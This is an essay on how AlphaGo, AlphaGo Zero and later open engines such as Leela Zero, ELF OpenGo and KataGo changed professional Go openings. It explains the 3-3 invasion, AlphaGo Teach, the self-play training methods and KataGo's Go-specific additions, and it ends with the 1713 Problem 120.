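Playing as Master, AlphaGo had invaded the corner under a lone 4-4 stone at move 19 against Kim Jiseok and at move 29 against Gu Zihao. Professionals were experimenting with the idea by March 2017. At first they still regarded the wall White got in exchange for the corner as an asset. To limit its value, they kept the initiative after taking the corner and used it to place a stone on the side in front of the wall.

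Li Zhe, a Chinese 6 dan, had a different explanation. He thought the invasion took away the 4-4 stone's base, the space near the edge where a group can make its two eyes. He considered an ordinary approach too gentle because it let White keep that base. He therefore saw the wall as a group that might need help. On 27 April he invaded at move 7 against Li Xuanhao, and at move 15 he placed a stone on the side, partly to threaten the wall. Ten moves later, according to Lin, it was hard to tell which side was attacking.

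Ke Jie adopted the invasion faster than anyone else. Lin describes four of his games from the weeks before Wuzhen, in which opponents tried different remedies:

- Lee Donghoon chose another continuation in the corner to gain the initiative, but later had to spend a move strengthening his own wall.
- Li Zhe closed off the lower side so that Ke could not make the wall useless there. The corner he had given up proved too big.
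- Dang Yifei added a stone to support his wall, which gave Ke time to invade elsewhere.
- Li Qincheng, facing an invasion at move 6, used his wall to surround territory. Players traditionally regard that as a waste of a wall, and Ke reduced the area and won.

These wins were weak evidence for the move, because Ke was the best player in the world and would have won many of the games with an ordinary approach. Professionals had the same problem in 1934 when they tried to judge the New Opening by Go Seigen's and Kitani's results. Ke's opponents were also new to these positions. Lin points out that both players in the last game missed the right moment for a simple exchange, which he attributes to inexperience.

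The self-play games were better evidence of what AlphaGo preferred, since both sides were equally strong and either could invade. Redmond counted early 3-3 invasions in only two of the 60 Master games but about 40 in the 50 self-play games. In American Go E-Journal's *AlphaGo-AlphaGo Game 3* (2017), he says that this version would invade whenever there was no urgent fighting, and that even the two earlier cases had shocked professionals. According to a later column in the same journal, top professionals were invading as early as Black's second stone, though a year before, any strong player would have laughed at a weaker one for doing so.

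By 2019 professionals routinely played the 3-3 invasion. *The Twenty Most Popular Current (2019) Joseki* (2019), a forum member's count of corner sequences in professional games from January to 21 November 2019, shows that the four most frequent were all 3-3 invasions. The most common occurred once in every three games. Professionals also still played the 4-4 point, since players make these invasions under 4-4 stones. Lin had warned in May 2017 that it was too early to call the 4-4 point a bad move.

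### AlphaGo Teach

On 11 December 2017 DeepMind put AlphaGo Teach online, a free library in which users could click through openings and see a win rate for each move. *Learn Go tips from Google DeepMind's champion AI, AlphaGo* (SiliconANGLE, 2017) reports that it contained 6,000 popular opening sequences, drawn from 231,000 human games and AlphaGo's 75 games against people. Aja Huang gave more details in an announcement that pookpooi copied into the forum thread *AlphaGo Teach discussion (Go Tool from DeepMind)*. AlphaGo extended every sequence by 20 moves, which brought the library to about 20,000 branches and 370,000 positions. The Master version of AlphaGo searched each position for nearly ten minutes, or 10 million simulations. A single copy would have needed about seven years to search every position.

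DeepMind ran a separate search for each move's win rate. Because the search is partly random, repeating it on the same position can give a slightly different result, and AlphaGo's preferred move did not always have the best win rate. Small differences between moves therefore meant little. In the forum thread, the amateur jeromie estimated after a brief look that common human moves were only about one percentage point worse than AlphaGo's choice. Another member, Bill Spight, thought even four points might be within the margin of error. If they were right, the library gave little reason to discard most ordinary openings.

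The library was also a poor record of professional habits. In the same thread, Fairbairn compared the human moves it showed in one position with those in about 90,000 professional games and found that the selection was quite different. He concluded that most of the library's human moves came from amateur games.

Professionals welcomed the tool. Ke Jie wrote that he would learn the game from scratch, according to Yicai Global's *DeepMind Unveils AlphaGo Teach to Inspire Players to Explore Ancient Game*, and Zhou Ruiyang thought players should forget their fixed sequences. Chang Hao (9 dan) was more careful, saying that it might not be the "standard answer" but gave players a vast space to explore. Uberdude, a British 4 dan amateur, worried in the forum thread that it would instead make openings as rigid as those of chess. EdLee replied that an opening can be a mistake by AlphaGo's standards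 and still be perfectly playable between people if no human is strong enough to punish it. His example was the formation of three stones in a row that Kitani had favoured in 1933.

AlphaGo Teach didn't explain its percentages, so players still had to test moves in other ways, including study groups and tournament games. In a thread called *Let's study AlphaGo's opening book*, a player reports that a professional's study group compared a new corner sequence with the old joseki and decided that White's new line was better. The professional singled out a peep, a move that threatens to cut two stones apart, as an important difference. Kim Jiseok (9 dan) tried one of AlphaGo's corner variations in an official game and won. One win is weak evidence that a variation is good, but other professionals could study how a strong human opponent had tried to refute it.

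### Other changes in the opening

AlphaGo's move 37 against Lee Sedol was so surprising because of a long-standing objection to shoulder hits, that they give away territory for influence. In *An Analysis of AlphaGo's Unusual Moves*, On and Jeong (2016) examined about 30 of the program's odder moves and found that it played shoulder hits very often. They connect this with AlphaGo's emphasis on the centre, where a stone high on the board can support several areas at once. According to *Language Has Two Parameters* (2026), professionals were experimenting with early plays on the fifth line within months of the match.

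Attachments, in which a player puts a stone directly against an enemy stone, had a similar reputation. The opponent's natural replies strengthen the stone being attacked, and two stones that enclose a corner are already strong. Players therefore tended to leave an enclosure alone until the surrounding position showed which attack would work. AlphaGo attached early, which makes the opponent choose a shape while the rest of the board is still open. The attacker can then plan around that choice and abandon the stone if necessary. Baker and Fan show a comparable exchange in the upper left corner, at D15 and E15, which strengthens White but improves Black's prospects over the whole board. Most players avoided such exchanges because they were certain to strengthen the opponent, while the benefit was uncertain.

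One target was the Chinese opening, in which Black's stones in two neighbouring corners work together with a third stone on the side between them. In early 2017, Uberdude noted in *Learning from the Master* that one professional routinely answered this formation with an attachment inside it. In one game, the professional's opponent replied with two moves that human players would often have considered crude. Uberdude suspected that these moves also came from AlphaGo.

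Extensions along the side lost some of their appeal more slowly. A wide extension from a corner had seemed a natural way to claim space and give the stones a base. In the forum thread *Has AI taught us anything new recently?*, a player says that strong humans were only gradually becoming convinced that a five-space extension is not automatically good, which he had noticed in AlphaGo Teach by early 2018. Players have to weigh a move on the side against moves in the corners, and the early 3-3 invasion had given them another corner move worth playing.

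AlphaGo also broke a firmer rule about the sides, the proverb that there is only defeat on the second line, where stones are so close to the edge that they secure very few points. In one game that Baker and Fan describe, AlphaGo played six stones in a row there for four points of territory. The stones kept two white groups apart, which was worth more than the territory, and AlphaGo then slowly reduced the influence White had gained.

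Several joseki disappeared from professional play. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, counted corner patterns, defined as the first eight alternating moves in a corner, in nearly 70,000 professional games played between 2003 and 2021 and recorded in the Go4Go database. The five most popular patterns before 2017 quickly became obsolete. The most popular pattern of the later years had hardly ever occurred before, and its share rose to 18.7 per cent. The combined share of the four leading patterns reached 37 per cent, after 15 years at 8 to 13 per cent. Choi and colleagues date the change from February 2017, when the first strong engine that professionals could run themselves came out, but the Master games had appeared only weeks earlier, and yearly figures cannot separate the two influences.

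Go AI Unpacked's *Joseki That AI Killed* lists the great avalanche, to which Go Seigen had contributed a famous variation, among the joseki that fell out of use because of AI. It overstates the evidence when it says engines "proved" such sequences to be mistakes, since an engine only estimates a win rate. But even a small estimated loss gives one player a reason to avoid a joseki. In a long joseki like the avalanche, that player also risks a much larger loss by forgetting a move.

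In other cases professionals kept the joseki and changed how it ended. The "Magic Sword" is a complicated family of sequences that usually leaves one player with the corner and the other with the side. AlphaGo often chose to let White be shut in, in exchange for territory. Earlier players would have thought this gave Black too strong a wall. Baker and Fan argue that the wall is worth less than it seems and may become a target if Black does not reinforce it. Li Zhe reasoned similarly about the 3-3 invasion. Kim Jiseok won his tournament game with this variation of the Magic Sword.

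The "flying dagger" (or "flying knife") grew out of the 3-3 invasion. After Black invades and extends once, White jumps ahead with a knight's move, one line across and two along, to press Black down instead of simply building a wall. The jump leaves a gap. Black pushes into it and cuts, starting a fight that can run for dozens of moves and spread well beyond the corner. A small mistake can lose the game, so players have to know much of the sequence in advance. Little earlier theory existed for this position, because it rarely arose while professionals avoided the early invasion. The sequence has stayed in use, and Shin Jin-seo played it against KataGo in 2026.

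The 2019 count of professional games shows how common some of these sequences had become:

| Corner sequence | Average frequency |
|---|---|
| Commonest 3-3 invasion | once in 3 games |
| Second commonest 3-3 invasion | once in 4 games |
| Shūsaku's diagonal move | once in 17 games |
| Flying dagger | once in 19 games |
| Shoulder hit against an enclosed 4-4 corner | once in 35 games |

The figures are approximate, since a sequence can occur twice in one game or arise from a different order of moves. They cover only 2019, so they do not show how much each sequence had spread. The exception is the early 3-3 invasion, which was almost unknown before 2017.

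How much openings appear to have changed depends on what one counts. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) describes the effect of superhuman programs on openings as modest and short-lived compared with four centuries of games. The corner patterns in Go4Go suggest a much more drastic change. The two findings are compatible, because a player can begin on the same points as before and then continue differently. Beheim's count of first moves would miss the 3-3 invasion, for example. Studies agree more about the timing. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found openings changed fastest shortly after AlphaGo and then stabilised. The paper's own measure, of how strongly the separate fights on a board depend on one another, peaked between 2016 and 2019 but had been rising since 2008.

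### Human precedents

Some players objected that AlphaGo's supposed discoveries were old human ideas, and for several moves the objection was reasonable. Go Seigen had begun his famous game against Shūsai in 1933 on the 3-3 point, the same opening that looked like an imitation of AlphaGo when Ke Jie played it in Wuzhen. In his late writings, Go Seigen also urged players to judge each corner sequence by its place on the whole board, much the same advice that professionals took from AlphaGo's games. But this general principle does not determine which move to play. Professionals had known his views for decades and still condemned the early 3-3 invasion.

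Other precedents came from individual players. Uberdude names Lee Changho, the leading player of the 1990s, as an earlier user of the attachment inside the Chinese opening. On and Jeong compare AlphaGo's interest in the centre with the "cosmic" style of Takemiya Masaki, who had built large central frameworks from the 1970s on. Both players had shown that these ideas could win games, but most of their colleagues treated them as personal taste. AlphaGo's results persuaded those colleagues to try them too.

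Even the 3-3 invasion had a partial precedent. In *Low Chinese*, moyoaji (2014) discussed constant 3-3 invasions against one version of the Chinese opening two years before the match in Seoul. In early 2017, Uberdude described such an invasion as already very common in that opening after White had approached the corner from outside. AlphaGo's version attacked a 4-4 stone that had no other stones around it and left out the exchanges that strengthened the wall. Lin names AlphaGo as the first strong player to do this. That invasion and the flying dagger that followed from it are the clearest examples of new play.

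The diagonal move of Shūsaku, a nineteenth-century master, is the clearest revival. Black answers an approach to a 3-4 stone by moving one point diagonally towards the centre. Shūsaku played without komi, so a solid, unhurried move was good enough for Black. Once White received komi, many professionals thought the move too slow. Engines rate it well even with komi, and by 2019 it was more common than the knight's-move retreat that had largely replaced it.

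## AlphaGo Zero and its open copies, 2017 to 2019

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in October 2017. It described AlphaGo Zero, a new DeepMind program trained without human games. The program started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. According to the forum thread *AlphaGo second paper released* (pookpooi, 2017), the journal had received the paper on 7 April, more than six weeks before Ke Jie's match in Wuzhen. DeepMind had therefore already written up AlphaGo Zero when Ke lost to a version of Master, its predecessor, which had started from human games.

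### The training loop

AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to judge positions. AlphaGo Zero has a single network with two outputs:

(p, v) = f(s)

Here, s is the position, p is a list of 362 probabilities (one for each point on the board and one for passing), and v is the expected result for the player to move, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Of the 17 input grids, 16 show both players' stones in the current position and the seven before it, and one shows whose turn it is. The inputs no longer include hand-designed grids for liberties and ladders. The weights start out random, so at first both outputs are meaningless.

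Training then repeats five steps:

1. The best network so far plays 25,000 games against itself. Before each move it runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The search chooses its path much as AlphaGo's did, with P taken from p, but it judges new positions by v alone, without playouts.
2. The search turns its results into new move probabilities, π, according to how often it tried each move. For the first 30 moves the program draws its move at random from π, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most-tried move.
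3. At the end of the game, the program stores every position with its π and with z, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise.
4. Other processors take random batches of 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games and adjust the weights to bring p closer to π and v closer to z.
5. After every 1,000 batches, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far and replaces it if it wins more than 55 per cent.

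The loop works because the search usually finds better moves than the network does alone. The network learns to predict, without searching, what the search took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from those better predictions. AlphaGo's cruder self-play rule had produced a network that concentrated too heavily on one move to guide the search well. AlphaGo Zero's training probably avoided this because π leaves some probability on other moves, and because DeepMind mixed random noise into the probabilities at the start of each search so that the search might try any move.

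With a random network, the search has reliable information only near the end of a game, where the rules determine who has won. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, found that Facebook's copy of the method had only a weak tendency to learn the endgame first and the opening last. Endgame and middle-game moves improved at almost the same rate, and opening moves slightly later.

The quantity that training reduces, called the loss, is

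l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

- (z − v)² is the error in the predicted result.
- −Σ π(a) log p(a), summed over all moves a, is large when the network gives little probability to moves that the search favoured. It is smallest when p equals π.
- c‖θ‖² is a small constant, 0.0001, times the sum of the squares of all the weights θ. It discourages large weights and so makes memorising the examples harder.

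Suppose a position has three moves. The search gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the network gives them 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The network's v is 0.2, and the player to move wins. The first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, and the second is about 0.90. Training raises the network's probability for the first move and lowers it for the second. Even if p came to equal π, the second term would still be about 0.80, because the search spread its probability over several moves.

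### What the human games were worth

DeepMind trained two versions of AlphaGo Zero from scratch. One had 20 blocks (groups of layers) and trained for three days on 4.9 million games of self-play. The other had 40 blocks and trained for 40 days on 29 million games. For comparison, DeepMind also trained a 20-block network on human games from KGS, using the same loss but setting the target probability π to 1 for the move the human had played. The human-trained network was stronger at first, but the 20-block self-play network overtook it within 24 hours.

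DeepMind then tested the networks on professional games:

| Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play, 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play, 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |

On this scale, a network that gave both players even odds in every game would have an error of 0.25. The self-play networks were worse at predicting professionals' moves but better at predicting which professional would win. (One sentence in the paper's manuscript reverses the result about winners, but the figures are clear.) Part of the advantage in predicting winners may come from the training settings, because DeepMind gave game results only a hundredth of the usual weight when training on human games, to prevent overfitting.

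That precaution worked. The new network trained on human games had an error of 0.185 on KGS games. When DeepMind had trained AlphaGo's value network on KGS games, its error on new games was 0.37, worse than calling every game even. So the earlier failure, which had led DeepMind to use self-play games, was not due to the human data alone.

The comparison shows that imitating strong amateurs leads to weaker play than learning from self-play. The human-trained network never went on to self-play, so the comparison didn't test whether human games are a bad place to start.

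After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero played AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, under the time limits used in Seoul. AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games, using four of Google's neural-network chips against AlphaGo Lee's 48. Much of the difference came from the design of the network. Silver and colleagues trained four designs on the same set of games and rated them on the Elo scale, on which a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. A newer type of layer added more than 600 points, and combining the two networks into one added about 600 more. A program with the new design and some training on human games might have beaten AlphaGo Lee just as easily.

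The match against Master is a closer comparison. Master had the same type of network, search and self-play training as AlphaGo Zero, and lost 89 games to 11. But Master had started from human games, used AlphaGo's hand-designed input features, and still included playouts in its search. Any of these differences could have held it back. AlphaGo Zero also played this match with its larger network after 40 days of training, and the paper doesn't say how long Master trained or on how many games. Isolating the effect of human data would require training two otherwise identical programs for equally long, one starting from human games and one from random play, and the paper reports no such experiment.

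In pookpooi's thread, John Fairbairn suggested that training on human games had left Master with mistakes that AlphaGo Zero never learned. This is possible, but we can't tell from the match whether it or another explanation is right. AlphaGo Zero did show that a program can become far stronger than any human without human games. Even without searching, its 40-block network was rated 3,055, close to the 3,144 of the complete program that beat Fan Hui.

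### Human joseki in self-play

The games from the three-day run show how AlphaGo Zero's play developed. After three hours it concentrated on capturing stones, like a human beginner. After 19 hours it played with some sense of territory, influence and which groups could live. A game from hour 70 has several connected battles and a complicated ko, and White wins by half a point. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, although people learn them in their first lessons. The Economist's *The latest AI can work things out without being taught* attributes this to the program's inability to extrapolate a simple repeating pattern.

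DeepMind also looked for professional joseki in these games and illustrated five that the program had rediscovered:

- the attach and draw back, the type of joseki in the games of 1916 and 2017 described at the beginning
- the small avalanche, a shorter relative of the great avalanche
- a press involving the 5-3 point
- a knight's-move pincer (a pincer is a stone on the far side of an approaching stone, which limits its room along the side)
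- a play at the 3-3 point after a pincer

DeepMind dated each discovery to the first game in which the sequence appeared, which is a low standard. None of the five sequences ever reaches a frequency of half a per cent on DeepMind's charts.

The corner sequences that the program played most often show more clearly how its play changed. At 10 hours it most often played a weak move, presumably the one at the 1-1 point, the extreme corner of the board. That move appears in DeepMind's charts. At 47 hours it most often played the 3-3 invasion. It later dropped that version for a variation that professionals did not know.

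Leela Zero, an open copy of AlphaGo Zero, went through a similar change. 361points' *Patterns From Recent, Strong LeelaZero Version* follows two answers to the 3-3 invasion through Leela Zero's training. The simpler one, bending round in front of the invading stones, appeared about a third of the way through and was most popular at about two-thirds. An answer found later, which AlphaGo also rated higher, then replaced it. 361points' *Patterns And Their Evolution Over Time In Leela-Zero Training Games* reports that even the invasion at the 1-1 point still appeared in fairly recent versions, about once in 250,000 patterns, and attributes this mostly to the deliberate randomness of the first 30 moves.

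These rediscoveries support traditional theory. When the earlier AlphaGo chose the same moves as professionals, it might simply have been repeating what it had learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero learned without them. In a commentary printed with Singh's *A big step for AI*, Andy Okun and Andrew Jackson of the American Go Association concluded that centuries of human play had "not been wholly wrong", since the program's openings and endgames had converged on human ones. The 3-3 invasion is weaker evidence than the other joseki. DeepMind calls it common in professional play, but professionals had begun to play it early in the game only that year, following Master.

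The percentages of matching moves are hard to interpret. Professionals and engines usually choose the same move when it is forced, such as one that saves a large group, and when they choose differently, the two moves may be equally good. Facebook's copy, ELF OpenGo, levelled off at matching about 46 per cent of the moves in professional games from 2011 to 2015, before the players could have copied AlphaGo. It reached that level in the first twelfth of its training and continued to get stronger long afterwards without matching the professionals more often.

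AlphaGo Zero also departed from human theory in ways that players could see at once. In 20 published games between AlphaGo Zero and Master, Uberdude (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, found the same unfamiliar corner sequence eight times, but found no example of it in a database of professional games. AlphaGo Zero took the same side each time and won seven of the eight games, but this is weak evidence about the sequence, because it won 89 per cent of the whole match. Master had also entered the sequence willingly. Uberdude noticed that AlphaGo Zero played pincers more often than Master, which was closer to human habits. Bill Spight thought the longer time limits might be the reason.

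In other positions AlphaGo Zero ignored an approach to its 4-4 stone and let the opponent approach from the other side too. The traditional reply to this double approach is a wedge between the stones, but 361points' *AlphaGo Zero Patterns* found no examples of it in the published games. The program may have tried the wedge during training and abandoned it. Okun and Jackson found some of its middle-game judgements "truly mysterious".

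Mok Jin-seok, a professional who directed South Korea's national team, had the impression after a few games that AlphaGo Zero played more like a human than its predecessors. Fan Hui, another professional, agreed that the games looked human but found them freer, though he was not an outside observer because he had co-written the paper. *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2021) quotes a stronger claim by David Silver, that AlphaGo Zero had understood all the Go knowledge people had accumulated over thousands of years. Rediscovering five joseki and showing a general command of the game fall far short of that, and a program can play better than people without having considered everything they know.

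### What people still supplied

DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), describes the program as "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge", but the paper lists the knowledge the program still used. The search used the rules to work out the position after each move and to score finished games. For training, DeepMind chose a scoring method that, unlike ordinary human scoring, works even when the players stop before settling their boundaries. The program also used the board's symmetry. A position has the same value when rotated or reflected, so one position could serve as eight training examples.

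The network's design came from image recognition, and DeepMind tuned the search settings with a network from a preliminary run. The tree search had developed over a decade of work on Go programs. But DeepMind removed the guidance against filling in one's own eyes that all earlier programs had used, so AlphaGo Zero had to learn not to do this.

People also chose the goal, which was to win by any margin. A different goal, such as winning by the largest possible margin, could have produced a different style. People set the komi too, at 7.5 points. Tian and colleagues later had ELF OpenGo play itself with one side searching twice as much as the other. With the extra search, White won 80 to 90 per cent of the games but Black won only 55 to 75 per cent, and Black gained almost nothing from it in the longest searches. They took this as a sign that a komi of 7.5 can be a considerable burden for Black.

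### Leela Zero

DeepMind released neither AlphaGo Zero's code nor its trained network, but the paper described the method well enough for others to rebuild it. The obstacle was the computing power needed to generate the self-play games. In Quanta Magazine (2017), Jackson predicted that strong Go apps would soon reach players and change how they trained.

In 2017 the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto released the code for Leela Zero, an open copy of AlphaGo Zero. It came without trained weights, and volunteers supplied the computing time to produce them, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes. Self-play games do not depend on one another, so many home computers could play them at the same time. By March 2018 Leela Zero had beaten a professional, Lee Hajin (4 dan). The training games were also public, so outsiders could follow the rise and fall of a joseki in much more detail than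 with AlphaGo Zero.

Leela Zero was not an entirely separate replication because, according to *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), it also trained at various points on data from ELF OpenGo's stronger networks, which probably sped up its progress. ELF OpenGo's networks had also learned without human games, so their data did not bring human moves into the training.

### ELF OpenGo

Facebook, which had far more computing power than the volunteers, modelled ELF OpenGo on AlphaZero, DeepMind's simplified successor to AlphaGo Zero, which also learned chess and shogi. AlphaZero skips the 400-game test and always uses the newest network for self-play. It won 61 per cent of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero (DeepMind 2018). Tian and colleagues trained small networks with each method for 12 hours, and the one trained in AlphaZero's way won all 100 games against the other. They attribute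 this to speed, because their processors no longer had to pause for tests.

The main training run used 2,000 graphics processors for self-play and eight for adjusting the network. It took about 16 days and produced about 20 million games. By the researchers' estimate, the network was superhuman after nine days. A single processor of the same kind would have needed almost 88 years to play the games. The trained network ran on one processor, however, so a professional could download and use it without repeating the training. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* reports that KataGo, a later open engine, reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of about 50 by one measure.

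Before the main run, an earlier version of ELF OpenGo played four of the world's top 30 professionals in 2018: Kim Jiseok (then ranked third), Shin Jin-seo (fifth), Park Yeonghun (23rd) and Choi Cheolhan (30th). Each played five games, and the engine won all 20. It had 50 seconds per move on a single graphics processor and did not search during its opponent's turn. The professionals had no time limit. Most games lasted three to four hours, and the longest took more than six. Facebook paid the players and offered a significant bonus for winning.

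This was a better test of playing strength than Master's 60 fast games, because the professionals could think for as long as they liked. The engine's estimate of its own chances fell suddenly in some games, for example over ladders, which it never fully mastered, but none of the players could keep the advantage. The researchers had changed the code while training this version, so nobody could reproduce it exactly. The network from the main run never played the professionals, so the evidence for its strength is that it won 60 per cent of its games against the version that did.

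ELF OpenGo beat Leela Zero by 980 games to 18. Leela Zero's network was smaller and only a few months into its training, so the score mostly reflects Facebook's advantage in computing power. Facebook published its code and a trained network on 2 May 2018. The Chinese company Tencent also released a trained network for its engine PhoenixGo, as *Learning to Play* notes.

Professionals had been able to use a public engine, the original Leela, since February 2017, and Choi and colleagues found that they used such engines heavily in training. From 2018 they could run superhuman engines. AlphaGo Teach covered only the openings that DeepMind had selected, but with Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo a professional could enter any position, including one from a game they had just lost, and try a different move.

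## KataGo and the return of human knowledge, 2019 to 2026

Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo stayed close to DeepMind's method, and both needed enormous computing power. David Wu, an amateur dan player and programmer at the trading firm Jane Street, found that changing the method greatly reduced the computing power needed. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, he explains that DeepMind had deliberately left out improvements specific to Go because it wanted to show how much a simple system could learn. That left many easy gains for others. Wu's engine, KataGo, appeared in 2019. It starts from random play and learns by playing itself rather than from human games, so Wu named it after kata, the sequences that martial artists rehearse without an opponent. But he put back some of the Go knowledge that AlphaGo Zero had left out, and people later supplied positions for KataGo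 to train on.

### Predicting ownership and score

AlphaGo Zero learned to judge positions from one piece of information per game, namely who had won. If a player lost because of one misjudged group, the result gave no hint of where the mistake was. KataGo's network therefore also predicts who will own each point at the end of the game and what the final score will be. For ownership, *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu's paper on the method, adds this term to the training loss:

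−w × Σ [ o log ô + (1 − o) log(1 − ô) ]

- o is 1 if the player to move ends up owning the point, 0 if the opponent does, and 0.5 if they share it.
- ô is the network's prediction of o.
- The sum runs over every point on the board, and w is 1.5 divided by the number of points.

Suppose the network gives a group covering 20 points a 90 per cent chance of surviving, but the opponent captures it. Each of those points adds about 2.3 to the loss. If the network gave the correct owner of each of the other 341 points a 99 per cent probability, each of them adds only 0.01. The captured group then accounts for 93 per cent of the loss, so training mostly corrects the network's prediction for that group.

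The score prediction also gave KataGo something to play for in a lost position. Engines that aim only to win tend to play very badly when they are far behind, because every move looks equally lost. KataGo's search values a final margin of x points as

u(x) = sign(x) + c × (2/π) × arctan((x − x₀) / b)

The first term is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In the second, x₀ is the margin the network expects before the search, b is the width of the board, and c was 0.5 at first and later 0.4. If White has given a large handicap and expects to lose by 30 points, losing by 25 instead raises u by about 0.08, which is enough for the search to distinguish better moves from worse ones. The curve flattens farther from x₀, so the program gains little by gambling on a huge margin.

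Wu also varied the games that KataGo practised on. For most of the 2019 run, half of the self-play games used the full board, and the rest used boards from 9 by 9 to 18 by 18. The komi was usually close to 7, but in one game in twenty it was chosen from a much wider range. In another one in twenty, Black received up to three free moves, like a handicap. The rules on ko and on capturing one's own stones also changed from game to game. Earlier programs modelled on DeepMind's had mostly kept all of this fixed. The variety made KataGo useful for teaching games and for reviewing games played under different rules.

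Users soon influenced what the engine reported. An early version gave the average final margin of its self-play games, which depended on how aggressively a particular network played. In the forum thread *Can We Stop Calling Kata "scoreMean" Points?*, Wu offered to replace this with an estimate of how many points a position is from fair, even though the change would make self-play several per cent less efficient. The 2020 KataGo release *New Run, JP Rules, Handicap play, Lead Estimation* included rules close to the Japanese ones and an estimate of the lead.

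### Ladders and the whole board

AlphaGo Zero learned ladders late, and ELF OpenGo never fully mastered them, because a network's filters carry information across the board only in small steps. Ordinary code can read a simple ladder reliably because each side has few choices.

AlphaGo had used code to give its network facts about the position, and KataGo brought this back. KataGo's input includes grids that mark the stones a ladder can capture, in the current position and the two before it, and the moves that would catch the opponent in a ladder. Other grids mark stones with one, two or three liberties, and areas that are safe even if their owner never plays there again. Writing on a forum as lightvector, in *A new run of KataGo released*, Wu explained that the network doesn't learn to find ladders but still has to learn what to do with the information.

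Researchers have also tried to improve the network's own reading. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combines the usual filters with transformer layers, which relate each point on the board directly to every other point. This raised the network's accuracy in recognising ladders from 59 to 80 per cent.

Wu's knowledge of Go also influenced the design of the network. The right move in a ko fight depends on threats elsewhere on the board, and a player who is ahead can play more simply. He therefore added global pooling, which computes the average and maximum of a filter's output over the whole board and feeds them back to every point. His paper still lists pooling as a general technique, because much the same idea helps image recognition networks.

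### What the additions were worth

KataGo became slightly stronger than Facebook's ELF OpenGo with about a fiftieth of the computation. Its main run in 2019 took 19 days on at most 28 graphics processors and produced 4.2 million games. The run used about 1.4 years of processor time, compared with about 74 for ELF OpenGo up to the point where Facebook's team picked its final network. KataGo won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo with equal searches, and 246 and 254 of 400 in two matches with equal time.

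Several of KataGo's savings came from methods that were not specific to Go. A quick search is enough to finish a game and see who won, but the network needs long searches to learn better moves. KataGo therefore ran long searches on a quarter of its turns and quick ones on the rest, and used only the long searches as training examples. It also learned to predict the opponent's reply. Finally, it tried unlikely moves a guaranteed number of times, then removed those tries from the training examples unless the move had turned out well.

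Wu measured what each addition contributed by training versions of KataGo for about two days, each with one component missing. The slowdown is how many times as much self-play the weakened version needed to reach the full version's rating.

| Component removed | Elo rating | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,329 | – |
| Ownership and score predictions | 1,139 | 1.65 |
| Global pooling | 1,153 | 1.60 |
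| Ladders, liberties and other Go features | 1,168 | 1.55 |
| Mixture of long and short searches | 1,242 | 1.37 |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | 1,255 | 1.30 |
| Guaranteed tries for unlikely moves | 1,276 | 1.25 |

If these factors simply multiplied, the two components specific to Go would reduce computation by a factor of about 2.6 and the four general ones by about 3.6, for a combined factor of roughly nine, far short of fifty. The tests left out other savings, such as starting with a small network and enlarging it during training. They may also underestimate the benefit of the general techniques, which was still growing after two days.

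KataGo's Go-specific components encode how scoring works, what a liberty is and how to read a ladder. Even these don't specify which moves are good, unlike the joseki and proverbs that professionals teach or the strong amateurs' moves that AlphaGo imitated.

### Positions that self-play misses

A program that learns from its own games learns most about the positions it tends to reach. If the search overlooks a good move, the training examples leave it out, and the next network rates it even less likely. KataGo's method notes show three positions in which an older network gave the correct move probabilities of 0.008, 0.03 and 0.11 per cent.

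The usual way to find good moves that an engine overlooks is to add random noise to its search. AlphaZero's method gives a quarter of the probability at the start of each search to randomly chosen moves, or about 2.5 per cent to each of ten moves. Most of these moves are useless. Wu noticed that overlooked good moves, however improbable, usually still rank above most other moves on the board, so KataGo directs half of the noise towards these higher-ranked moves. He warns that he never tested this change separately.

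A good move can also look bad at first, and the search then drops it. This is why KataGo guarantees a minimum number of tries:

n = √(2 × P × N)

P is the move's probability after the noise is added, and N is the number of simulations so far. A move with a probability of 2.5 per cent gets at least seven tries in a search of 1,000 simulations, which may be enough to make its value clear.

These methods help only if the position comes up. Two strong copies of the same program avoid many mistakes that people make, and some shapes that people find natural or problem composers find interesting never appear in their games. KataGo already started one game in twenty from openings made deliberately odd with random moves. Such moves are unlikely to produce a complicated position in which every stone matters, but people can supply one.

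### Problem 120

The most thoroughly documented example is a problem from 1713. Inoue Dosetsu Inseki, head of one of the four Japanese Go houses, compiled a collection called *Igo Hatsuyoron*, and many players consider its 120th problem the hardest ever composed. It fills the whole board, and Black is to play. At its centre is a formation called a hanezeki, in which a string of more than a dozen stones has one liberty left, but the opponent loses a larger fight by capturing it at the wrong moment. Players had studied the problem for centuries and published books about it. In the best line they knew, Black won by three points.

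Engines were nearly useless on this problem. In ordinary games a big string with one liberty is almost always lost, and the networks had learned to apply this pattern too broadly. Thomas Redecker, who had co-written a website analysing the problem, had publicised how engines failed on it. According to Jane Street's *Updates and a New Run*, Wu contacted him in 2019 and then trained KataGo on the problem for a week, starting from the strongest network of that summer.

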